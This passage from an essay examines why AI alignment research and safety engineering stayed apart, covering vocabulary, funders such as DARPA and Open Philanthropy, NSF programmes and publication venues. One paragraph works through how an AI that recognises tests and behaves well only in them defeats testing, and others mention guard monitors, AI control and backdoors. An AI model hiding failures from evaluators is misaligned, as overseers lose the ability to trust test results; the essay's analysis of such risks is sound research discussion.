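Engineers usually know what a product is for, where people will use it and what it must do. Alignment researchers often can't assume any of this, and some engineers agree that this causes trouble. Khlaaf criticised AI researchers for misusing engineering terms, but also warned against borrowing engineering methods carelessly. For example, failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part of a machine can fail and traces the consequences. It suits hardware that breaks at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. A learned model is even harder to analyse this way, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

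Khlaaf thought that the risks of general-purpose models were intractable to evaluate without an operational design domain, and proposed defining one for each use. It would cover the application, the people involved, the ways into the system, the groups the system might harm and the assets at stake. Khlaaf pointed out that aviation authorities similarly approve particular designs rather than vehicles in general. This approach would help with a hospital chatbot that writes appointment letters, but much less with a model that millions of people use for any purpose they choose, or with one that might pursue its own aims outside any approved use.

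Verification has a similar limit. Formal methods can prove that a program meets its specification, but somebody has to write the specification first. In a forum discussion about academic research, an alignment researcher objected that nobody knows how to specify "recognises kittens", let alone "doesn't manipulate us". For the same reason, proving that a small change to an image won't alter a network's answer does little to show whether a chatbot is honest.

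Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two veterans of software assurance, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), a two-page paper for a workshop at the IEEE's software reliability symposium, they called aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and urged researchers to build systems that use AI safely instead. They arranged systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car is near the first end, and its engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and add a separate guard that checks its outputs. A general language model that carries out tasks on a computer is near the other end.

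Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guarding gets harder along the scale. For the language model, a correct result isn't easy to define or check for, and the guard will often need AI too. Making sure that the guard does what people want is then another alignment problem, though it may be an easier one, since a guard can have a narrower job than the system it monitors. Their approach is still most convincing for the cars and robots that the engineering workshops studied, and least convincing for the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Bloomfield and Rushby considered the existential threat from superintelligent AI remote and attention to it a distraction, but engineers could reject that forecast and still use guards.

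Deception is a different problem because it undermines testing. Suppose a system does something dangerous in 1% of real uses. If tests resemble real use, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Suppose instead that the system recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves well in those. Its chance of failing any one test falls to 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, and 300 tests have only a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure. Getting back to 95% would take about 300,000 tests. Engineers have long known that tests can be unrealistic, but ordinary brakes can't recognise a test and change their behaviour.

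If supervising systems more capable than people is the sort of problem that matters most, alignment researchers had a good reason to give the workshops little attention. A researcher working on it in 2019 could reasonably have preferred that work to reading about pedestrian detectors. But this reason applies only to methods that depend on a written specification or honest test results. It doesn't apply to looking for common causes of failure, using several layers of defence, or having someone other than the designer check a design.

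That explanation also applies only to people who knew about the work they were turning down. According to Englander, many AI safety researchers had never heard of assured autonomy. A forum post, *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, says that people concerned about AGI had a long history of not knowing or not caring about "AI safety" in universities, because the term didn't usually mean safety from AGI there. Not using this work may have been sensible for many of these researchers, even if they never decided against it.

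### How relevant was the academic work?

Alignment researchers have argued about this directly, though usually about academic AI in general and not about safety engineers. In about 2020, one post on a forum where many of them write made a rough estimate of how much academics contributed to solving the problem of controlling AGI, mostly without meaning to. The author started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and estimated the relevant share with a formula:

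relevant share = (*K* × *o* × *t*) + (*S* × *t*)

Here *K* is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *o* is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and *t* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. The author counted a unit of academics' relevant work as a fifth of a unit of deliberate alignment work, to allow for their lack of focus.

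The shares in this example are invented to show what drives the result. If *K* is 85%, *S* is 5%, and *o* and *t* are both 10%, the relevant share of 90,000 academics is 0.0085 + 0.005 = 1.35%, or 1,215 people, who count as 243 after the discount. A review of alignment research in 2019 covered only about 110 researchers, so academics would be contributing more than the alignment community. But if *t* is 2%, the 243 falls to about 49. Nobody had measured *t*, and its value is more or less what the two sides disagree about. The author had little confidence in the exact numbers but thought academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of dedicated researchers.

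The first commenter gave this roughly a 30% chance of being right. The commenter wrote that alignment probably needs "really focused attention" and that people trying to do something else probably won't help much with its core problems. The commenter guessed that the alignment community did about 70% of the work by value. With the invented numbers above, 1,215 academics would produce 30% of the value and 110 dedicated researchers 70%, so each academic would contribute about 4% as much as a dedicated researcher, a discount of 96% instead of 80%.

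Others were less sure. One commenter thought that not knowing about existential risk might make a researcher's work 10% less useful or 98% less useful. Another, who was introducing AI into hospital radiology clinics, had found distributional shift to be a huge problem, and their team was building extra models to check, for example, that an image showed the right body part. This commenter argued that companies had strong commercial reasons to solve such problems anyway. On this view, alignment researchers could safely leave robustness work to others, though they would still have to read the results they relied on.

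In 2024, an AI researcher at Ericsson compared four alignment topics with existing academic research and argued that alignment researchers were not reading enough. The researcher found that alignment papers often failed to cite closely related work that used different terminology. One topic was debate, a proposed method of supervising AI in which two systems argue and a person judges between them. The original debate paper didn't mention roughly two decades of research on formal argument between software agents, although other researchers later used that kind of formalism to make debate precise. The Ericsson researcher also thought that people who study the inner workings of neural networks could learn from formal verification.

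A commenter replied that this was sometimes like asking why a paper on human psychology didn't cite one on mice. The researcher answered that authors should at least browse the literature using similar keywords. But that is hard when the terminology differs, which was the researcher's original complaint. The later work on debate is good evidence that at least one neglected literature was relevant. For the other topics, the researcher argued that a connection existed but deliberately didn't explain how it would solve an alignment problem, so it is harder to say what alignment researchers missed.

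### Which differences are verbal?

The systems safety engineer who wrote in 2026 blamed both sides. The engineer wrote that some traditional safety professionals refuse to see AI risk as a problem at all, and that many underestimate how new the alignment problem is and assume their methods will carry over. In the engineer's view, alignment researchers are right to reject that assumption, but they sometimes also reject everything engineers know about assurance.

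Other engineers have been just as critical of their own profession. In August 2024, a safety engineer wrote to a safety engineering mailing list, under the heading *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, to complain that of the people they knew who were involved in an effort to write AI standards, perhaps one or two had any prior experience with AI technology. If that was typical, alignment researchers who sought engineers' advice on learned systems might not always have found much.

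The same engineer from 2026 thought that robots and advanced AI fail in mostly the same ways, and that the differences were mainly in language. That seems right about how failures begin. Incomplete requirements and specification gaming start from the same mistake, and two AI supervisors with the same blind spot can fail together, just as two pumps with the same flaw can. The remedies differ more. Closing one gap in a cleaning robot's requirements may be enough if the robot is weak, but a stronger robot will find the next gap, and a good test record is much less reassuring when the system can recognise tests. The substantive difference between the fields is that safety engineering's remedies need a written specification, a bounded use and honest test results, and this difference grows as AI becomes more capable.

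Even so, much of what SafeAI published dealt with the same problems as alignment research, in either different words or similar ones. Half of the items in its 2023 proceedings were on robustness, uncertainty and security, which machine learning researchers in both fields discuss in much the same terms. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* used the same word as IBM's paper, "backdoor", but didn't cite it. A single missing citation could be an accident, but neither unfamiliar vocabulary nor a different research problem can explain it.

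## Did separate funders keep the fields apart?

Funding might explain the parts of the divide that differences in vocabulary can't. During SafeAI's five years, the Pentagon was a major funder of assured autonomy, while alignment research depended on a few philanthropists and AI companies. If researchers mostly read and cite what helps them win grants, separate funders could keep the fields apart without anyone intending it.

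### How a budget could shape a reference list

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme shows how this might work. DARPA (2017) announced it that August, hoping to make systems that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones, more predictable. Its manager, Sandeep Neema, later gave keynotes at both SafeAI and WAAS. His slides for potential applicants, *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), started from the time and money that ordinary testing requires. One estimate for self-driving cars was 11 billion miles of driving, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion. The researchers' task was therefore to replace most physical tests with mathematical proofs, simulations, and software that monitors a system while it runs.

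Neema suggested targets for each phase of the programme, though applicants had to propose their own:

| Target | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (15 months) | Phase 3 (15 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing needed for monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials, as a share of the usual number | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

The usual number of trials was 10,000 to 100,000, so the final target was 10 to 100.

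Researchers had to demonstrate their tools on shared test vehicles. Neema's example was an autonomous ship that would follow the rules for avoiding collisions at sea and later learn to trail a vessel trying to escape. A team on such a project would have little use for a paper on corrigibility, because it wouldn't reduce the number of sea trials. The team would cite work on verification and control, partly because the experts judging its proposals knew that work. Its doctoral students would learn the same literature, and some would later judge proposals themselves. After enough rounds of funding, the field's reference lists could reflect the funder's definition of the problem without the funder ever telling anyone what to cite.

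The sums were large for a young field. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists a programme budget of $15.7 million for fiscal 2018 and $17.5 million for 2019, and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. One recipient, the research institute SRI, received $2.02 million, according to its *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. By January 2020, DARPA (2020) was reporting progress on air, land and underwater vehicles. WAAS opened later that year with a case study of an underwater vehicle, so DARPA's choice of test problems may have influenced the workshop too, though the workshop's published programme doesn't identify the study's funder.

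But DARPA's definition left room for alignment research. Neema also wanted safer reinforcement learning and monitors that detect distributional shift. These are close to two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so DARPA's researchers could have cited that paper without straying from their task. Engineers did sometimes read such work. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), an engineering survey, discusses all five problems and cites FLI and MIRI's support as a sign that AI safety is important. The programme's web page, DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, promises public tools for both commercial and military use, so alignment researchers could have tried them without a DARPA grant.

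European funders also wanted AI to work safely in particular products. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity with roots in ship safety, backed the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York. In France, the government and large manufacturers supported Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy AI for industry. York's programme has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and its blog covers subjects such as drones in mines, the decommissioning of nuclear plants and the treatment of sepsis.

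York's researchers still took an interest in the other field. Ward's account of the two communities appeared on the same blog, and in December 2024 John McDermid wrote there about an FLI review that gave six leading AI developers low scores for safety.

### Who paid for alignment?

Alignment research began with very little money. A history of the field's research directions, compiled in 2026, covers 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations. They span 129 actors and 18 research directions. For each event, the history gives a primary source, the year, the type and any sum of money involved. Only nine of the events date from before 2014, and they involve almost no recorded money.

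That changed after FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, soon became the field's main donor. According to the history, its annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, and peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. However, $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI. The remaining $13.2 million was a bit less than DARPA's 2018 budget for Assured Autonomy. The history lists FLI grants totaling $39 million.

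Open Philanthropy's stated concern was "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", a much broader problem than preventing ship collisions. Many of the university researchers it paid to work on this were in machine learning. One of its lists of recipients includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Dan Klein of Berkeley. Grants like these could help explain why alignment researchers had closer ties to machine learning conferences than to engineering workshops.

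The way a funder finds applicants can also exclude outsiders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute as grants. According to *FAR.AI Grant Program*, it had too little capacity to evaluate open applications, so it considered only people nominated by experts with strong track records. Under that rule, a safety engineer unknown to these experts couldn't get a grant. FAR.AI planned to invite public proposals later.

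AI companies added to this money with grants for outside researchers:

- OpenAI offered $10 million for work on the safety of superhuman AI. The topics in AI Singapore's *Superalignment Fast Grants* (2024), a copy of the notice, include interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.
- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million.
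- Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grants, total support had reached £27 million.

All three came after SafeAI's last meeting in February 2023, so they can't explain why alignment researchers paid little attention to the workshop while it was running. In those years the philanthropic money came mainly from Open Philanthropy and a few others, including FLI, which was helping to organise SafeAI.

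### Does research follow the money?

The history's main finding about funding is that money and research attention often arrive years apart. Its author measured attention by searching arXiv for each direction's key terms, then compared the result with the grants:

attention ratio = *P* / (*a* × *G*)

Interpretability received only about $1 million in grants but produced about 37 times as many papers as that money would predict at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. Research on evaluating dangerous capabilities also started before most of its money arrived. One of its best-known groups began in 2022, but the history lists no specific grants for such work before 2024, then almost $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Governance showed the opposite pattern, with funding ahead of papers.

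If researchers simply followed grants, interpretability should have been a tiny subject. But the ratio of 37 probably overstates researchers' independence from funders, because a list of grants leaves out the salaries that AI companies pay their own staff. Anthropic, for example, has a large interpretability team, whose members had an employer who wanted the work even if they didn't follow a funder.

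The author also warns that keyword searches are noisy, that recent years have more events partly because they were searched more thoroughly, and that explanations of why a direction rose or fell are interpretation.

The history counts government programmes in several countries but omits some of the main funding for safety engineering. Its 79 grants come to $763.6 million. The totals for each funder account for that whole sum, and they include only $10 million from DARPA, for a programme other than Assured Autonomy. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's money for York is also missing. The history can therefore show that money and research diverged within alignment and nearby subjects, but not whether separate funders kept engineers away.

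### A programme with money from both sides

A better test is a programme that mixed the two kinds of money. In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for research on "safe learning-enabled systems", in partnership with Open Philanthropy and its main donor, Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set a budget of $20 million over two fiscal years, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

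Someone from the alignment side evidently helped bring this about. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a LessWrong post, announced the programme "after a year of negotiation" and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. One commenter was delighted, citing an estimate that worldwide spending on AI safety in 2020 was $10–50 million. DARPA had requested $25.6 million for Assured Autonomy alone that fiscal year, so the estimate probably left out engineers' safety work. In a separate discussion of NSF money, a critic thought alignment already had so much funding that even a substantial NSF contribution would make little difference.

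NSF's call for proposals combined ideas from both fields. The behaviours NSF wanted researchers to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to specification gaming. NSF also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of learned models, but excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at standard tasks. The LessWrong post praised this rule as a way to keep out work that would speed up AI progress, though a commenter pointed out that the rule was narrower.

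The application form suited engineers better than alignment researchers. Applicants had to describe a system's learned components, state what safety meant for the whole system, list the environmental assumptions under which it would hold, and plan how to validate it. NSF accepted evidence from experiments as well as proofs, but it returned any proposal missing these sections without reading it. An engineer working on a drone could fill in the form easily, while an alignment researcher worried about a general-purpose model that deceives its testers would have struggled to list the conditions under which the model was safe. Only American universities and certain nonprofits could apply, which also excluded the alignment teams at AI companies.

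NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Judging by NSF's summaries, nine were about subjects such as self-driving cars, robots, power systems, reinforcement learning and unfamiliar data. The other two were about generative AI. A Harvard project covered the technology's safety in the "near and long term", and a project at UCLA and Illinois aimed, among other things, to align AI systems with human values. So at least nine of the 11 projects would have fitted into an ordinary programme on safe autonomy or machine learning.

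The researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of those with grants came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software, such as drones). The organisers therefore also invited people from machine learning theory and language processing. They said AI safety would need ideas from four research communities: formal methods, machine learning theory, foundation models, and how people interact with AI. Alignment wasn't one of the four, though some alignment researchers would count as foundation model researchers.

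About five of the workshop report's 16 references have authors closely linked to alignment, such as Hadfield-Menell and Dan Hendrycks. Four of the five are in the discussion of attacks and defences, and NSF had ruled that research on securing systems against adversaries was outside the programme, so those references more likely came from the invited guests than from the grants. One workshop report also can't show what the grantees cite in their own papers, which would be the real test of exchange between the fields.

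On this evidence, sharing the cost had a modest effect at most. But if reviewers matter as much as money does, the programme was a weak test of whether separate funders kept the fields apart. NSF staff still chose the reviewers and made the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) went further with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a similar approach and cites the programme's founding document. Its authors include Stuart Russell, FLI's Max Tegmark, and the verification researchers Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia. Barrett had earlier worked with Mykel Kochenderfer, of the WAAS committee, on verifying neural networks. David Dalrymple, the first author, directed ARIA's programme, so he could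 define a problem that needed both fields from the start. But the paper doesn't show that funding brought its authors together, since people who already wanted to collaborate would have been the most likely to join.

### Which came first?

The same doubt applies to the whole argument, because funders may have followed a division that already existed. Safety engineers had worked together for decades before DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. On the alignment side, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, turned to the risks of AI in 2005, ten years before Open Philanthropy spent its first million dollars on the subject. An engineer defined the problem that DARPA then paid other engineers to solve in Assured Autonomy. DARPA's profile *Dr. Sandeep Neema* credits Neema with conceiving the program and lists cyber-physical systems among Neema's research interests.

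This makes it very unlikely that funders created the division, though they could still have preserved it through practices such as FAR.AI's nomination rule. Separate funding probably reinforced the division only fairly weakly, since NSF's joint money went mostly to familiar engineering projects and researchers on each side could read the other's papers without a grant.

Better evidence could come from people who changed funders. If alignment papers made up 1% of an engineer's references in each of the three years before a first alignment grant and 6% in the years after it, that would suggest the grant changed what the engineer read. If the share had already risen from 1% to 3% to 5% before the grant, the interest probably came first and attracted the money. Some of the early rise could come from preparing the application, so it would help to look at rejected applicants too.

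NSF could make that comparison, because it has the reviewers' ratings of every proposal. Applicants who narrowly missed a grant should be similar to those who narrowly won one, so a later difference in their citations would probably be due to the grant. But NSF planned only about nine awards a year. If 6 of 20 winners later cited alignment work and 2 of 20 near-misses did, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 24% of the time. A clear answer would require pooling data from several programmes.

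The end of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, planned for 2022, offers another test. If the programme's targets had kept engineers from reading about alignment, those engineers should have cited alignment research more once the funding stopped, with a larger increase than among similar engineers who never had a DARPA grant. The comparison is needed because ChatGPT came out the same year, and many people without DARPA funding also began reading about alignment.

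## Did publication habits and separate venues keep the work from being read?

The SafeAI organisers put the proceedings online for free, so anyone could read the papers. But an alignment researcher had to know that a paper existed and think it was worth reading. The two fields publish so differently that a good result in one could easily have gone unnoticed in the other.

### One result, two routes

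Papers submitted to the SafeAI workshop by its deadline of 11 November 2022 were presented in Washington in mid-February 2023, about 94 days later. The committee announced its decisions some time after 30 November and wanted final versions by 15 December. The papers appeared in a CEUR-WS volume. The sister workshop, AISafety, took just as long in 2024, with a deadline of 2 May and a meeting on 4 August.

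The alignment researcher posts the discovery on the Alignment Forum the same evening. Readers comment over the next few days, the researcher fixes a mistake one of them found, and in December somebody writes a follow-up that cites the post by its web address. Kirchner and colleagues found that by 2022 alignment researchers were producing over 400 forum posts and preprints a year. At that rate, about 100 more would appear before the engineer gave the talk.

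| Route | Speed | Review | Length | Main audience | Where people can find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI or AISafety | About three months to the meeting | At least two committee members (AISafety 2024) | Set by the organisers | A few dozen people at the workshop | CEUR-WS, dblp |
| Workshop with an IEEE volume | Varies | Formal peer review | Varies | Engineers or computer vision researchers | IEEE Xplore or a free conference archive |
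| AAAI's alignment track (2027) | 101 days to a decision, 179 to the conference | Conference peer review | 7 pages plus references | AI researchers | AAAI proceedings, dblp |
| Preprint | Days | Little or none | No fixed limit | Anyone following the subject | Preprint site, Google Scholar |
| Forum post | Same day | Comments and votes | No fixed limit | Alignment researchers | The forum, web search |

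An IEEE volume looks more official than the other ways of publishing workshop papers, but papers aren't guaranteed a place in it. For a systems engineering workshop in 2026, IEEE reserved the right to leave papers that didn't meet its quality standards out of Xplore, its digital library. The computer vision conference CVPR puts its workshop papers in a free archive with page numbers and ready-made citations. The first paper listed in CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)* (2024) explains a vision model's decisions in terms of concepts in order to check them. This is interpretability research, so some alignment researchers would have had good reason to read it.

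Workshop papers were fairly easy to find. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2024* (2024) lists that year's papers individually, and *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety 2024)* (2024) has a permanent identifier. Commercial databases were patchier, and Scopus searches missed more than half of the SafeAI items counted earlier. An alignment researcher with a search engine could still have found most of SafeAI. But commercial databases don't cover forum posts at all, so an engineer who searched only the usual databases would have missed much of alignment research. Indexing therefore better explains why engineers might not have read alignment research than why alignment researchers might not have read workshop papers.

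Publication speed doesn't explain much either, because engineers can post preprints too. IBM's team posted its backdoor paper as a preprint, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* still left it out almost three years later.

### What did alignment researchers read?

The Alignment Forum was a deliberate alternative to conferences and journals. It officially launched on 29 October 2018, 90 days before the first SafeAI workshop, according to a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (Pablo, 2022). The founders wanted a place where top researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join in. They wrote that two decades earlier they might have put the same effort into a conference or a journal.

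The claim that about half of alignment researchers call the forum their main platform is often cited as evidence of its importance. It comes from one question in a 2022 survey with 22 respondents, so "about half" means roughly 11 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 31% to 69%. The sample wasn't random, because the organisers posted their call, *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research*, on LessWrong, where regular forum users were the most likely to see it. They also invited "prospective" researchers to answer. At least one later forum post cited the result to suggest that much of the field's publishing went through a single site. That may well be true, but Kirchner and colleagues' collection of more than 2,000 forum posts is much better evidence for it.

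The survey question was also about where people published, not what they read. In other answers, respondents complained that they had too many papers and posts to read and that the relevant ones were hard to find. One wanted help finding out whether somebody had already had the same idea under a different name, which would have saved "a lot of time". This person evidently knew that useful work might exist in another vocabulary but had no good way to look for it.

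Many alignment researchers handled the volume of new work by relying on the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised it and often added an opinion. The newsletter had already linked to Englander's post about the engineers. One issue shows that it sometimes covered the engineers' subjects in more depth, and that work by researchers who published at SafeAI could appear in it.

The issue's main item was a paper on safety integrity levels, which engineers use to set the highest acceptable failure rate. To reach the weakest level used in aviation, an image recognition system that processes ten frames a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997, or at most about one error every 930 hours. The paper compared certifying AI as software with certifying it like a human operator who has to pass tests.

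Rohin Shah, who wrote most of the summaries, guessed that systems built mainly on neural networks would have to be treated more like operators, because their tasks are often too vague to have a precise error rate. People score below 99% on many image datasets because the right label is often debatable. So Shah had read the engineering argument and doubted part of it on the grounds that nobody can write the specification, an objection some engineers share.

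José Hernández-Orallo, one of SafeAI's founders, was the first author of another paper in the issue. It sorted AI research into 14 kinds of technique and 10 kinds of system. It found that safety research on a new approach lagged about five years behind the approach itself, and that safety researchers neglected approaches that weren't dominant. Shah wasn't convinced that they should study a wider range of approaches. If the dominant approach gets 50% of research but ends up in 80% of the systems people use, it could make sense to devote 80% of safety research to it.

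A third paper, by John Burden and colleagues, came from SafeAI's 2020 proceedings. It proposed discussing AI risk in terms of how capable a system is, how general that capability is, and how much control there is over the system. So at least one workshop paper reached the newsletter's readers, though the issue included no opinion on it.

The newsletter credited both papers to a tip from Haydn Belfield of CSER, which co-organised SafeAI. They got in partly because Belfield knew both communities. A paper from the IEEE vehicle workshops would have had less chance of such a tip. One issue can't show how often papers got in this way, but someone could check in an afternoon by comparing the newsletter's public spreadsheet of summaries with SafeAI's proceedings.

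These examples also show that a paper can be read without shaping an agenda. Shah commented on two of the three papers, and both times gave reasons to doubt part of the argument.

It also took effort for academics and forum readers to read each other's work. In the comments under *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment is doing and why*, one person pointed out that academics would find the large number of forum posts as hard to summarise as forum readers found academic work. Another reported hearing academics in AI safety call the forums an echo chamber that nobody else reads.

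### Would more review have helped?

Even researchers who found a paper from the other field might not have trusted it. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, complain that workshops have poor quality filters, cost a lot to attend and don't count as formal publications for a researcher's career. They are nearly as critical of forums, where popular posts can get deep scrutiny but most posts get little expert review. An engineer who found an alignment post with three comments would have had trouble telling whether it was good. An alignment researcher could have had the same trouble with a paper from a workshop that accepted 28 of 48 submissions.

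The second worry seems a weak reason for alignment researchers not to have read the workshop papers, because they were used to reading work with no formal review. It better explains why they didn't submit their own. A forum post brought them more readers than a SafeAI paper would have, and a conference paper did more for their careers.

Safety engineers have a more specific reason for caution, because in their field someone other than the designer is supposed to check a safety claim. In Navaie's small July 2026 pilot, none of the ten alignment papers cited an independent check. All four papers on safety evaluation or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on human feedback or interpretability did. Reporting habits may therefore depend more on a paper's subject than on the field as a whole.

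Ordinary peer review wouldn't have changed the count of zero, because reviewers rarely repeat experiments. Navaie proposes that at least one outside team should try to break each major safety claim. That would make alignment papers more convincing to engineers, but it does little to explain why alignment researchers didn't read the workshop papers, most of which probably had no independent check either.

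### Did alignment move to machine learning conferences?

Alignment researchers may have bypassed the workshops because they had better places to publish. A 2026 project examined all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
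|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems
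- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The table counts only the first class. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. None of the topics was assurance, verification or hazard analysis. A paper on how to test a pedestrian detector would probably have gone under reliability, so the count leaves out most safety engineering.

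According to the project, the boundaries between the classes are fuzzy, but a steady error rate couldn't have produced the growth in safety papers. If all nine safety papers in 2019 were mistakes, the model would be wrongly labelling one paper in 300 as safety, which would account for only about 40 of the 999 in 2026. However, the model may recognise recent vocabulary more easily than older terms. Nine also seems low for 2019, when there was already plenty of research on adversarial examples, so the model must have put most of that research in other classes.

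The timing counts against the idea that alignment researchers ignored SafeAI because they preferred these conferences. In 2019, six of SafeAI's 22 items were on alignment, while the three conferences together had nine safety papers. By 2023, SafeAI had two alignment items and the conferences had 101 safety papers. The conferences could therefore help explain why alignment researchers stopped submitting to SafeAI, but not why they paid it so little attention at the start. About 91% of the conferences' safety papers date from 2024 or later, after SafeAI's last known meeting.

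Much of the growth also came from newcomers. The project searched the papers for links to a list of safety organisations and funders. It found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 that it could retrieve in full. It missed some links, including, by its own estimate, about a tenth of affiliations, but too few to change the conclusion. Machine learning researchers were taking up alignment problems, and they were likely to cite the machine learning papers they already knew.

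Interpretability and alignment training made up almost half of the total. AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, had only nine papers in eight years. Control is probably the part of alignment research closest to the engineers' idea of guarding an untrusted component, but it still appears mostly in preprints and forum posts, so an engineer who followed only the big conferences would have missed most of it.

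### What happened to SafeAI?

Pedroza and colleagues summarised SafeAI's February 2023 meeting as usual, but no later edition seems to have followed. Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues' report on AAAI's 2024 workshops lists the 35 in the programme, and SafeAI isn't among them. The front page of SafeAI's website still shows the 2023 edition, with speakers still to be announced.

AAAI's workshop programme was growing. It had 32 workshops in 2023, and *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2025 AAAI Conference* (Alon, Annunziata and colleagues) lists 49 two years later. But AAAI (2024) also ran a main-conference track called "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI", with its own volume of proceedings, and an author with a good paper on robustness would generally have chosen that over a workshop. The track may have drawn papers away from SafeAI, though the workshop's organisers don't appear to have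 explained why they stopped holding it.

At the sister workshop's 2024 meeting, Pedroza and colleagues had keynotes on aviation rules for AI and on France's Confiance.ai programme. One session was on generative AI, but none of the eight papers had a title about alignment.

Other meetings have since covered some of SafeAI's topics. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, described a 2025 AAAI workshop on datasets and tools for evaluating safety. A year later, AAAI's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?* listed alignment, robustness and verifiability in its subtitle. Engineers also kept their own venues. The 2024 workshops at SAFECOMP, a safety engineering conference, included the seventh on AI safety engineering. *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* reports that the workshops together accepted 36 of 64 submissions, which makes them much bigger than AISafety.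 UCLA's *IWASS 2026 ESREL* announces a session on autonomous systems for specialists in risk and reliability.

### The newer shared venues

AAAI's alignment track is the best test so far of whether a prestigious shared venue brings the fields together. Its proceedings grew from 586 pages in 2025 to 979 in 2026. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists 106 papers in the track that year. Three are about backdoors, the subject of SafeAI's first best paper in 2019, so a topic that won an award at an engineering-minded workshop now counts as alignment.

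Fewer titles concern safety engineering itself. One mentions assurance, and none mentions hazards or safety cases. The total rises to seven, or about 7%, if we include titles on requirements, fuzz testing (feeding a system large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail), incident reporting, and provable or certified properties. A paper's methods may not be clear from its title, but there is little sign that engineers arrived in large numbers.

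The track's rules may be part of the reason. Since its call for the 2026 conference, AAAI (2025) has asked reviewers whether a paper places itself "within the field of AI Alignment" and discusses earlier approaches from that field. An engineer with a good paper on common mode failures in AI supervisors would have to read up on alignment first. That is reasonable for an alignment track, and engineers could learn something from it. But alignment researchers face no matching rule to cite safety engineering, so the rules encourage engineers to read alignment research without helping engineering ideas reach alignment researchers.

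The call for 2027 is a little more welcoming. AAAI (2026) expanded the keyword list from 12 to 22, including a new entry for "Auditing and Assurance". It also invites work on third-party assessment and incident reporting, which safety engineers have done for decades.

The Alignment Journal's founders want to attract researchers from neighbouring fields. Its first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, called peer review in alignment "particularly fragmented". The founders expect to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper and to publish a reviewer-written summary of each article, including its strengths and weaknesses. They tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of a 2025 conference, at about $850 a paper. The summaries could help engineers who can't judge an alignment paper alone.

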